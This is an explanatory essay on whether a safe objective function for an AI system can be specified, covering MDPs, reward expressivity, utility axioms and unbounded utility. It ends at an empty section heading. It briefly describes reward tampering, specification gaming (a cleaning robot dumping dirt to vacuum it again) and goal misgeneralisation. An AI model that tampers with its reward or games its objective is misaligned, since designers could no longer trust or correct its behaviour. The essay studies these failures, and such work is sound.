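# Whether a safe objective function can be written down: expected reward in formal models and in the real world

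## The question, and the formal model it comes from

An objective function assigns numbers to outcomes or behaviour, and people build or train an AI system to score highly on it. It can be the points in a video game, the ratings that users give a chatbot, or the share of a floor that a robot leaves clean. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, asked what it would mean to implement a "safe" objective function in the real world, and whether anybody would want an agent to maximise such a function. He gave three reasons for doubt: an agent that can affect its own reward may do best by tampering with it, real training is limited and may leave a system far from the function's maximum, and designers often shape rewards to help a system learn rather than to describe the result they want.

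The phrase "maximise expected reward" comes from a mathematical model in which it has an exact meaning. Ngo asks how much of that meaning the phrase keeps outside the model.

### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error, using a numerical score. Their usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which comes from optimal control, a field of engineering. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, describe it as a loop. At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The response follows fixed probabilities, written p(s′, r | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. These probabilities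 depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this "Markov property" as a requirement on the state, which must include anything from the past that still matters for the future.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Comparing policies takes a single number for each, and the usual choice is a discounted sum of rewards. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value of policy π from state s is then

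V_π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over every course events could take when the agent starts in s and follows π, weighted by probability. This average is the policy's expected reward. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, later rewards count for more. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting by γ is like assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. A discount factor of 0.9 then corresponds to an interaction that lasts about ten steps on average.

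Most real systems do not observe the state directly. A robot's camera shows only what is in front of it, and a picture of a door may match many places in the same building. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models such cases. The world still has a state, but the agent receives only observations, which may be noisy. A good policy therefore has to use the whole history of observations and actions. It can do so through a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and which the agent updates by Bayes' rule as observations come in. The best policy can then be defined over belief states in the same way that an MDP defines it over states.

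The problem is well defined once the complete model is given: states, actions, probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ below 1. For MDPs in which all the sets are finite, Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, works through the proofs that the textbook leaves out. The discounted sum always converges, because its absolute value can't exceed the largest absolute reward divided by 1 − γ, so every policy has a definite value from every state. There is also a best policy, which does at least as well as every other from all starting states at once, so nobody has to choose between a policy that is best from the kitchen and another that is best from the hallway. As the survey chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, such a policy need not randomise.

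Discounting matters to these results. Flemming describes a corridor of three cells, without discounting, where entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the agent will act perfectly from the next step onwards, it loses nothing by stepping left now, because it can still collect the reward later. Left and right therefore have equal value at every step, and an agent that picks freely among actions of equal value may move back and forth between the first two cells for ever without collecting the reward.

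A best policy can exist even if no one can find it. Sutton and Barto list three assumptions behind solving for it exactly: the designer knows the environment's dynamics accurately, there is enough computing power, and the states have the Markov property. They call these "rarely true in practice". Backgammon satisfies all but the second, but with about 10²⁰ states it would have taken the computers of the day thousands of years to solve. For POMDPs, Murphy describes the exact computation as "wildly intractable". The objective is still precise, because the model determines which policies are best, and learning algorithms are designed to approximate them.

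### A cleaning robot

Consider a robot that cleans a house. Its state is the position of the robot, the dirt and the furniture, and its actions are moving and vacuuming. As long as it works honestly it earns 0.5 at every step, without end. The value of honest work is

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

which comes to 5 with a discount factor of 0.9, to 50 with 0.99 and to 500 with 0.999. In terms of the chance of stopping, the robot expects to work for 10, 100 or 1,000 steps at half a point each.

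The robot could also spend ten steps mapping the house, earning no reward, and then clean a little better, earning 0.6 per step.

| Discount factor | Value of cleaning from the start | Value of mapping first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 54.3 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 594 |

The house and the rewards are the same in every row, but the best policy changes with the discount factor γ. A complete objective therefore needs a discount factor as well as a reward function. The table also shows that when γ is close to 1, a small permanent gain in reward per step is worth a long wait.

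*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists the assumptions needed to treat the real world in this way: time steps, a definite state and action at each step, an agent free to choose its actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. Everitt and colleagues consider these assumptions fairly mild, since continuous time can be divided into small steps and the laws of physics do not change from day to day. The state can be the layout of dirt and obstacles for a robot vacuum cleaner, but they suggest that for an agent acting in the wider world it may have to be the state of the entire universe as physics conceives of it.

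They do question the assumption that a designer can assign a number to each state so that maximising the numbers received amounts to doing the task. The textbook definition includes a related assumption. Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how the computation works but has no direct control over it. This boundary between the agent and its surroundings is a convention in the model, but in a house, a physical chip computes the robot's reward, and that chip is either inside the robot or among the objects around it.

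### Reward, signal, utility and loss

Arguments about safe objectives often depend on what the speaker means by "reward". A reward function is a mathematical rule that assigns a number to each state or experience. A reward signal is the number that physically reaches the agent or its training process, whatever produced it. In an MDP, the signal equals the function's output by definition, apart from any random noise the model specifies. In practice, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, someone implements the reward function as a program on a nearby computer, sensors supply its input, and the signal is whatever comes out. They also distinguish the reward the agent observes from the intended reward, which would correctly express what the designer wants. The reward a designer implements in place of the intended one is a proxy. For the cleaning robot, the intended reward might depend on how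 clean the floor is, while the proxy depends on a dirt sensor's reading.

A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are for whoever holds it, and it involves no signal. For example, a woman can want her grandchildren to flourish after her death, though she will never observe it. Murphy correctly points out that choosing a policy for its expected sum of rewards is an instance of maximising expected utility, which makes utility and reward easy to confuse. But it is a special case, in which the stream of rewards is what has utility. An agent that cares about its reward signal behaves like one that cares about clean floors only as long as clean floors are the best way to get the signal.

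A training loss, by contrast, is a number that a learning algorithm tries to lower by adjusting a model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine how the model behaves. Reinforcement learning often adjusts parameters in a similar way, but to raise expected reward. In the policy-gradient methods that Murphy surveys, the algorithm treats expected reward as a function of the policy's parameters, estimates which small changes would increase it, and makes them. The algorithm uses the reward to compute these changes. When the policy later chooses an action, its input is a state or an observation and need not include the reward.

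### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) is about the gap between the score used in training and whatever the trained system goes on to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser, and how its objective might differ from the loss. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger distinguished outer alignment, the problem of getting the loss function to match what humans want, from inner alignment, the problem of getting the model's own objective to match the loss function.

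Suppose the designer rewards the robot for each gram of dirt it picks up. The reward function then favours emptying the bag on the carpet and vacuuming up the same dirt again. This is a failure of outer alignment. Suppose instead that the reward is right, but every training house had dirt only on its wooden floors. The robot may have learned to go over wood, in which case it will neglect the carpets in a carpeted house. That would be a failure of inner alignment. Steven Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem*, notes that the literature also calls the outer failure "specification gaming" and the inner one "goal misgeneralization". The LessWrong wiki's entry on outer alignment warns that both failures can occur together and that even experienced researchers often cannot tell them apart.

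### Safe to maximise, or good to train on

An objective is safe to maximise if its best-scoring behaviour, found by an arbitrarily capable agent, would be acceptable. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a November 2020 post by Hubinger, defines outer alignment in this way. It calls an objective function outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", have aims that humans could accept. The infinite data matters because, as one reader objected in the comments, a model with finite data can always get a perfect score by memorising the answers, which does not seem aligned with anyone's intent. Another comment grants that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment then "starts breaking down as a concept".

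In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo leaned towards judging an objective by whether training on it produces an acceptable system, whatever behaviour would score best on it. His example was dog breeding. Taken to its abstract extreme, the way breeders select dogs would reward a dog that takes over the world, but nobody worries about this because breeding does not in practice push dogs' motives in that direction. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (CHAI, 2023) summarises a broader objection from a December 2022 essay by Alex Turner. A common strategy is to capture what people want very precisely in a loss function, train on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argued that each of these steps involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

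A reward can meet either standard and fail the other. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best-scoring behaviour is harmless, since the robot gets out, but training shows no improvement, because a slow escape earns the same reward as a quick one. Sutton and Barto also warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces. Such a reward might well help a beginner, but a program that maximised it could take pieces even if that meant losing the game.

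Filan argued for worrying about the maximum anyway. If a person can think of an unwelcome strategy that would raise the score, a smarter system can think of it too, and training will favour systems that use it. Ngo replied that the key question is whether the system will want to use it, which depends on a messy process of training on many examples. His answer seems right about dogs, but it is less reassuring about a system that training has made good at finding high scores. For such a system, it is still worth knowing whether the objective is safe at its maximum.

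### Six conditions

For an objective to be safe to maximise in the real world, all of the following have to hold.

1. A reward function can express the goal. Sutton and Barto state as a "reward hypothesis" that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. It is only a hypothesis, and one of their exercises invites readers to look for goal-directed tasks that the MDP framework cannot usefully represent.

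2. The expectation exists. For the cleaning robot it does, and it is 5, 50 or 500. With unbounded rewards, or with no discounting and no end, the sum may be infinite or may never settle, and "the policy with the highest expected reward" may then pick out nothing.

3. The signal is the one that the function assigns. If the reward function gives 0.5 for a step of honest work, then 0.5 has to arrive, and the robot must not be able to make some other number arrive in its place.

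4. The function's input tracks what the designer cares about. A reward program can run exactly as its author wrote it and still score a dirty floor as clean, because the information that reaches it is false. Everitt and colleagues treat interference with this information as a separate problem from interference with the program.

5. Small errors do not ruin the optimum. Designers will get some detail wrong, and Byrnes warns that an AI whose motivation is just slightly off may still bring about outcomes that its designers never intended.

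6. There is a determinate goal to write. In chess there is: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Elsewhere, as the LessWrong entry observes, people do not understand their own intentions well, and conveying everything behind a request may require conveying the whole of human values. If no fact settles what the designer wants, then skill at writing reward functions will not help.

An objective could meet all six conditions and still leave open whether a trained system pursues its reward at all. In the interview with Filan, Ngo said he had been moving away from a clean split between outer and inner alignment and preferred to think of a spectrum. At one end is a system guided entirely by a reward function, and at the other is a policy that was trained with a reward function but no longer refers to it. He expected real systems to fall in between, because reward functions are so useful.

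## Which goals a reward function can express

According to the reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed in 2004, maximising expected reward can capture any goal. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a goal and on what it takes for a reward function to express one.

If a goal is just one desired policy, the hypothesis is true. For any policy that names one action for each state, a reward of 1 for taking the named action and 0 otherwise makes that policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" on this reading and instead identify a goal with a ranking of all policies. Training in a complex environment seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward also has to rank mediocre policies correctly. An objective may need to get much more of the ranking right to be good for training than to be safe to maximise,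 which only requires acceptable policies at the top.

### A goal that no Markov reward fits

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions that could occur). Her reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result as holding in any finite environment, which is too strong because in an environment with only one state, Alice can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable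 action and 0 for the others.

The counterexample needs two states and two actions. Suppose the cleaning robot moves back and forth between the kitchen and the hallway, whatever it does, and has a red mop and a blue mop. Its owner does not care which mop goes with which room, as long as the two rooms never share one. Let k_red and k_blue be the rewards for using each mop in the kitchen, and h_red and h_blue the rewards in the hallway. The robot starts in the kitchen and returns there every second step, so using red in the kitchen and blue in the hallway is worth

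V(red, blue) = k_red + γh_blue + γ²k_red + γ³h_blue + … = (k_red + γh_blue) / (1 − γ²)

The values of the other three policies have the same form. Adding the two acceptable policies together, and then the two unacceptable ones, gives the same total:

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = (k_red + k_blue + γh_red + γh_blue) / (1 − γ²) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The left side is never larger, so no reward function can rank the policies as the owner wants. For example, if she rewards red in the kitchen and blue in the hallway, that pairing gets the highest value, but the equally acceptable reverse pairing gets the lowest. Abel and colleagues add that no other choice of transition probabilities or discount factor would make this goal expressible.

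The same equation applies if the owner accepts every policy except blue in both rooms. She can rank the three acceptable policies above the fourth by giving red a higher reward than blue. But she can't also make the three equal in value, because the fourth would then have to equal them too.

To see how common tasks with no fitting reward are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no fitting reward, and the share with a fitting reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. There are natural examples too, such as telling an agent on a grid to pick any direction and keep to it.

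The robot's owner can easily solve this by adding the last mop used to the state and rewarding the robot for switching. The original state was Markov in the textbook's sense because it contained everything needed to predict the next room, but it left out something she cared about.

### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked what conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite sequences of observations and actions, called histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every history length from some point onwards, its lottery is preferred or ranked equal. Four of their five conditions are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which characterise preferences that maximise expected utility.

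*Completeness* means that, for any two lotteries, the holder of the goal either prefers one or is indifferent. It allows someone to be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but not to be unable to compare them. Bowling and colleagues cite work on justice and mercy as virtues that may not be comparable. A designer who wants a court to be both just and merciful, but has no view on how to trade one off against the other, violates this axiom. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the axiom also fails for living things, because no single scale ranks organisms in different ecological niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. That may be right about evolution, but it has little bearing on a goal that a designer wants to write down.

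*Transitivity* requires that anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. This rules out cycles. Most goals satisfy it, but a reasonable-sounding rule can violate it. Suppose a taxi company prefers whichever of two driving plans is better on at least two of three criteria: safety, punctuality and energy use. On these criteria, in that order, plan X ranks first, second and third, plan Y third, first and second, and plan Z second, third and first. The company then prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, which is a cycle.

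*Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change which of the two you prefer. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Goals that constrain an average can violate this, as in a case adapted from Bowling and colleagues. A delivery robot has a risky route that earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, and a safe route that earns 0 and scores 1. Its designer wants to maximize expected earnings while keeping expected safety at 0 or above. The risky route alone violates the constraint, so she prefers an even mix of the two routes. Now suppose a coin flip sends the robot down the safe route on tails, and the designer chooses only what happens on heads. If she chooses the risky route, the robot earns 0.5 on average and scores 0 for safety. If she chooses the even mix,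 it earns 0.25 and scores 0.5. Both plans satisfy the constraint, so she now prefers the risky route to the even mix because it earns more.

*Continuity* means that when A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, at some probability of getting the apple rather than the chocolate, you would like the gamble exactly as much as a banana. A homeowner breaks this axiom if she thinks that no amount of extra cleaning is worth any risk of burning the house down. She prefers a fairly clean house to a gamble between a very clean house and a fire whenever the probability of fire is above zero, and prefers the gamble when it is exactly zero, so no probability makes the two equally good.

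The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is the new one, and it concerns time. Write t·A for the lottery in which the experience t comes first and A follows. If the first four axioms hold, the goal has a utility function u, and the fifth requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each t such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Putting the same experience t before two futures may shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t, but it must not reverse that difference. Suppose γ(t) = 1, a coin flip decides between two futures, and the robot has to recharge for an hour before one of them. Its owner must then be indifferent to which future the recharging delays, even if she likes one much better.

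The goal with the two mops breaks this axiom. Let A be using the blue mop in the hallway and B be using the red mop there. A is better if the red mop was used in the kitchen, and B is better if the blue mop was. In both cases, the difference in utility between A and B would have to equal u(A) − u(B) times a nonnegative number, which is impossible because the difference is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

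Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every experience t and history h, where the empty history has utility 0. Applying the formula repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. This is the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount can vary from one experience to another. The designer does not choose the discount separately, because her preferences determine it.

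### The agent's observations and the designer's

The theorem applies to both subjective and objective goals, as Bowling and colleagues call them. A subjective goal concerns the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent can compute its reward from what it sees. An objective goal concerns the observations of a designer, who works out the reward and sends it to the agent as an extra signal. In that case, the axioms apply to the designer's preferences over her own histories.

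The difference matters when one of them sees more than the other. Suppose the robot can sense only the dirt beneath it, while its owner can look around the house. She can reward it for a clean house, even though it couldn't compute that reward itself. She can also remember things for it. If each of her observations includes a note of which mop the robot used last, she can reward the robot for switching mops based only on her latest observation, even if the robot keeps no such record.

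Objective goals are more relevant to a designer who wants a safe system, but they are still goals about what somebody observes. If the owner cares about dirt under the sofa but neither she nor the robot ever looks there, no preference over her histories can distinguish a house with that dirt from one without it.

### A reward that remembers everything

Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists if it may depend on the whole past. Let the reward for experience t after history h be the change in utility that t brings:

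r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

In the sum of these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. Maximising the expected sum is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues say that the first four axioms make the hypothesis hold "trivially" in this sense.

In practice this reward is of little use. Computing it requires a complete memory of the past, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or outside observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it. The number of histories also grows exponentially. If the robot could have ten different experiences at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories after 100 steps. Calling the history itself the "state" would make the reward Markov formally, but the robot would never be in the same state twice, so it could learn only by generalising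 from similar histories. The formula also starts from u, which assigns a value to every history, so the designer would have to settle what she wants in every possible case before computing any rewards.

For some goals, a little memory is enough, as with the mops. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its designer strongly dislikes variance in the total, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. No policy can do this without a record of the first reward, but including that reward in the state solves the problem.

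### Several objectives, risk, and what must stay possible

Designers often want several things at once. David Silver, Richard Sutton and others argued in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that one number could represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse utilities. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that weighting limits which compromises an agent can find. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two objectives. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy gets 0.4 and one of the extreme policies gets at least 0.5, so an agent that maximises the weighted score never chooses the balanced one. Vamplew and colleagues also consider it unsafe to build a general intelligence around a single number, and recommend keeping the objectives separate.

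Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards reproduces it too. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot rank policies by their lowest score on any of the rewards, by the number of thresholds they reach, or by one reward subject to a minimum on another. It also cannot express strict priority, in which the second reward only breaks ties in the first.

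A single reward function can't always express a ranking by worst score. Suppose a designer scores actions on two criteria and ranks them by the lower score. One action scores (1, 0) and another scores (0, 1), so each has a worst score of 0. Flipping a coin between them scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, so the designer ranks the coin flip above both actions. But under any single reward function, the coin flip's expected reward is the average of the two actions' rewards, which can't be higher than both.

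More memory does not help here, because the preference breaks independence. But this is a problem for the hypothesis only if such preferences are reasonable. In environments with finitely many possible trajectories, if no function assigning numbers to whole trajectories captures a ranking of lotteries over them, the ranking must break continuity or independence. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues wonder how much a designer gains from being able to express such a ranking.

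The delivery robot example gives some reason to doubt that designers need goals that violate independence. The designer forbids the risky route but allows the robot to choose between the two routes by coin flip. Whenever the robot takes the risky route, pedestrians face the same danger under either plan. If the designer cares about harm to pedestrians, she can subtract a penalty for harm in each history, which satisfies independence. Violating independence is easier to justify in other cases. If the two scores are benefits to two people, the coin flip gives each of them a fair chance. Hamidi and Deacon describe an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a set limit. The best policy for that goal may have to be random, such as foraging half the time.

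To illustrate risk aversion, Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the sure 5. Economists model such caution with a utility that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root of the total. The sure 5 then has a utility of about 2.2, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.7. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can have a total equal to such a curved function of the first reward's total on every conceivable trajectory. The first total can only be rescaled and shifted by a constant. Maximizing the expected square root does satisfy the first four axioms, so a reward with memory can express it, by giving a reward at each step equal to the increase in the square root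 of the running total.

Skalse and Abate also consider modal goals, which are about what must stay possible. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent need not return, as long as it could. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this goal, for instance by penalizing the agent for entering a state from which it cannot get back to the start. But the designer has to work out which states those are, and they differ between environments. If a robot shuts a door behind it, it may be able to return in one house but not in another where it can't open the door. Skalse and Abate proved that no single ordinary reward expresses a modal goal in all environments, unless the goal did not actually depend on the environment.

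### Strict priority for safety

The homeowner who will accept no added risk of fire violates only the continuity axiom. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if the other axioms of expected utility hold without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers. The first entry decides which list ranks higher, and later entries matter only in a tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this result to sequences of decisions, modeled as lexicographic MDPs.

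In the main example, one kind of outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. A utility vector with two entries is then enough. A safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility) and the disaster gets (−1, 0), so the first entry of a lottery's expected utility is minus the probability of disaster. An agent choosing between two plans takes the one less likely to end in disaster, and compares ordinary utility only if the probabilities are equal.

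A large penalty does not have the same effect. If the penalty for a fire is 1,000,000 points, an agent will still accept a risk of just under one in a million to gain a single point. Raising the penalty lowers the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that in a known, fixed environment an ordinary reward may be enough for a particular task.

They also proved that a finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as an ordinary MDP does. This is not guaranteed for problems with constraints on averages. The proof assumes that every entry is discounted, so as it stands the result does not cover their safety example, in which a disaster counts equally whenever it happens. They add that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody is willing to trade off, and that optimising such objectives remains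 difficult.

### Finding the function

Abel and Ho describe reward as syntax, like the words of a sentence, whose meaning is a preference over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank policies identically. Changing a reward function can alter its meaning. In their example, a runner preparing for a marathon rewards herself each time she improves on the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, her best plan is to keep slowing down and improving again.

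A safe way to add such encouragement is to choose a function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over an endless run with bounded Φ, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy, so it shifts all their returns equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. To judge whether a reward is safe, a designer therefore has to examine how it ranks policies in the environment where the agent will act.

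Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that turns a task into a set of linear inequalities and either finds a fitting reward or reports that none exists. It runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but that input includes the complete transition probabilities and the list of acceptable policies. With three actions and ten states, there are 59,049 deterministic policies to sort into acceptable and unacceptable. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task may have a fitting reward in each of several environments but no single reward that fits it in all of them. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a reward that fits the task.

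Bowling and colleagues also have an algorithm that builds the reward from preferences that satisfy the five axioms. Somebody has to supply those preferences, and psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often violate the standard axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. Because of this distinction, such choices don't refute the theorem, but a designer still has to infer people's goals largely from what they say and do.

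For any policy that assigns one action to each state, there is a reward function that makes it the only optimal policy. So if an acceptable policy of this kind exists, there is also a reward function that is safe to maximise in that environment. But writing the reward function this way requires knowing the right action in every state, and a designer who knew that could program the actions directly.

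## When expected reward has no definite value

When infinitely many outcomes are possible, the average that defines expected reward may not exist. Bounded rewards and discounting together prevent this by keeping every policy's value within R/(1 − γ) of zero, where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value and γ is the discount factor. This bound does not depend on the Markov property, so it also holds when the next reward depends on the entire history.

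Without discounting, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Every plan has a definite value below 1, but waiting one more step always earns more, and an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

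If rewards are unbounded, expected reward can be infinite or undefined. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible n adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. The Pasadena game, which Christian Tarsney discusses in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), uses the same tosses, but the player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The expected payoff is then 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which sums to about 0.69 in this order but to about 1.04 if two gains are added for every loss. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so the expected payoff is undefined.

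### AIXI and de Blanc's theorem

An agent that considers every world a computer could simulate has games like these among its hypotheses, so the problem arises even if nobody offers it one.

AIXI is the standard model of such an agent. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence with unlimited computing power. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it plans in a weighted mixture of all of them:

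ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e | a)

Here ν(e | a) is the probability that environment ν responds to the actions a with the observations and rewards e, and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. The usual weight is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment with K = 10 therefore gets four times the weight of one with K = 12. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in this mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent earns more than AIXI on average under these weights, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

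AIXI's rewards normally lie between 0 and 1. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) examined similar agents whose utility has no upper limit. He assumed the utility depends only on the agent's perceptions and that a program can compute it. He proved that the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, and that it is undefined if the utility also has no lower limit.

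In the proof, expected utility is a sum with one term for each computable environment, equal to the environment's probability times its payoff. The proof shows that infinitely many of these terms are at least 1. Some environments produce a fixed sequence of perceptions whatever the agent does. Because the utility function is computable and unbounded, a program can search for a sequence whose utility is at least any given number and then produce it. The payoff in such an environment can therefore be as large as any number a program can output.

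Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B(n) exceeds every computable function of n infinitely often. De Blanc assumes a computable lower bound on the probability of each program's environment, so the probabilities can't shrink that fast. For infinitely many n, the payoff is therefore larger than 1 divided by the probability, and their product is at least 1. For example, a 100-bit program has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰ under AIXI's prior but can easily output a number with ten billion digits.

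Experience does not help the agent, since some of these environments reproduce everything it has perceived so far before they give their reward. Discounting does not help either. With γ at 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of its size, but another environment gives a reward a million times as large. If cleaning the house and burning it down both have infinite expected utility, the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

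### Four ways out

One of the four ways De Blanc lists to escape the theorem is to let utility depend on the world rather than on the agent's perceptions. He concedes that his assumption about perceptions is questionable, since people care about their families and not just about perceiving them. Dropping the assumption stops the proof from applying, but it doesn't guarantee that expected utility has a definite value. The number of happy people in the world, for example, has no obvious upper limit. In the comments on his 2022 post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Paul Christiano says he suspects that the expected number diverges under his own beliefs about which worlds are possible.

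Another way to make expected utility converge is to use a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions. This length has no upper limit, but if the i-th program has a weight of about 2⁻ⁱ, the utility grows only like the logarithm of i, so the sum converges. However, nobody could implement such a function exactly, and this one would favour random noise.

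The agent could also consider fewer environments, though this risks excluding the true one. Or it could give environments with enormous payoffs very low probabilities, which commenters on Christiano's post call a "leverage penalty". One commenter points out that unbounded utilities cause no trouble as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough. But a prior based on program length does not make them improbable enough, so designers would have to add the penalty.

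The simplest approach, according to de Blanc, is to bound the utility function. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, describes a drawback. Suppose utility can't exceed 1,000 and an agent can have 999 for certain. Any plan with a 0.2% chance of ending at 0 is worth at most 998, so the agent rejects it, however much good it would otherwise do. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories timid. They prove that every theory of how to value gambles is timid, or is reckless enough to give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, or violates transitivity. Timidity seems the most tolerable of these faults in a machine meant to be safe, although a timid agent with a score near its maximum might also do a great deal to remove a small risk to that score.

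Christiano gives a reason to bound utility that does not depend on computers or priors. Suppose a lottery awards prizes worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Replacing any prize with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up is an improvement, since half of 3 is more than 1 and half of 9 is more than 3. But if every prize is replaced this way, the new lottery awards each prize with the same probability as the old one, so an agent that likes each replacement would have to prefer the lottery to itself. Several commenters would rather give up comparing lotteries with infinitely many prizes than give up unbounded utility.

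In a real system, the reward is already bounded, because a computer stores it as a number of limited size. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number, for example, can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A useful bound has to be much lower, because a hypothesis with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a payoff of 10³⁸ would still add 10⁸ to the value of a plan.

### Probability that goes missing

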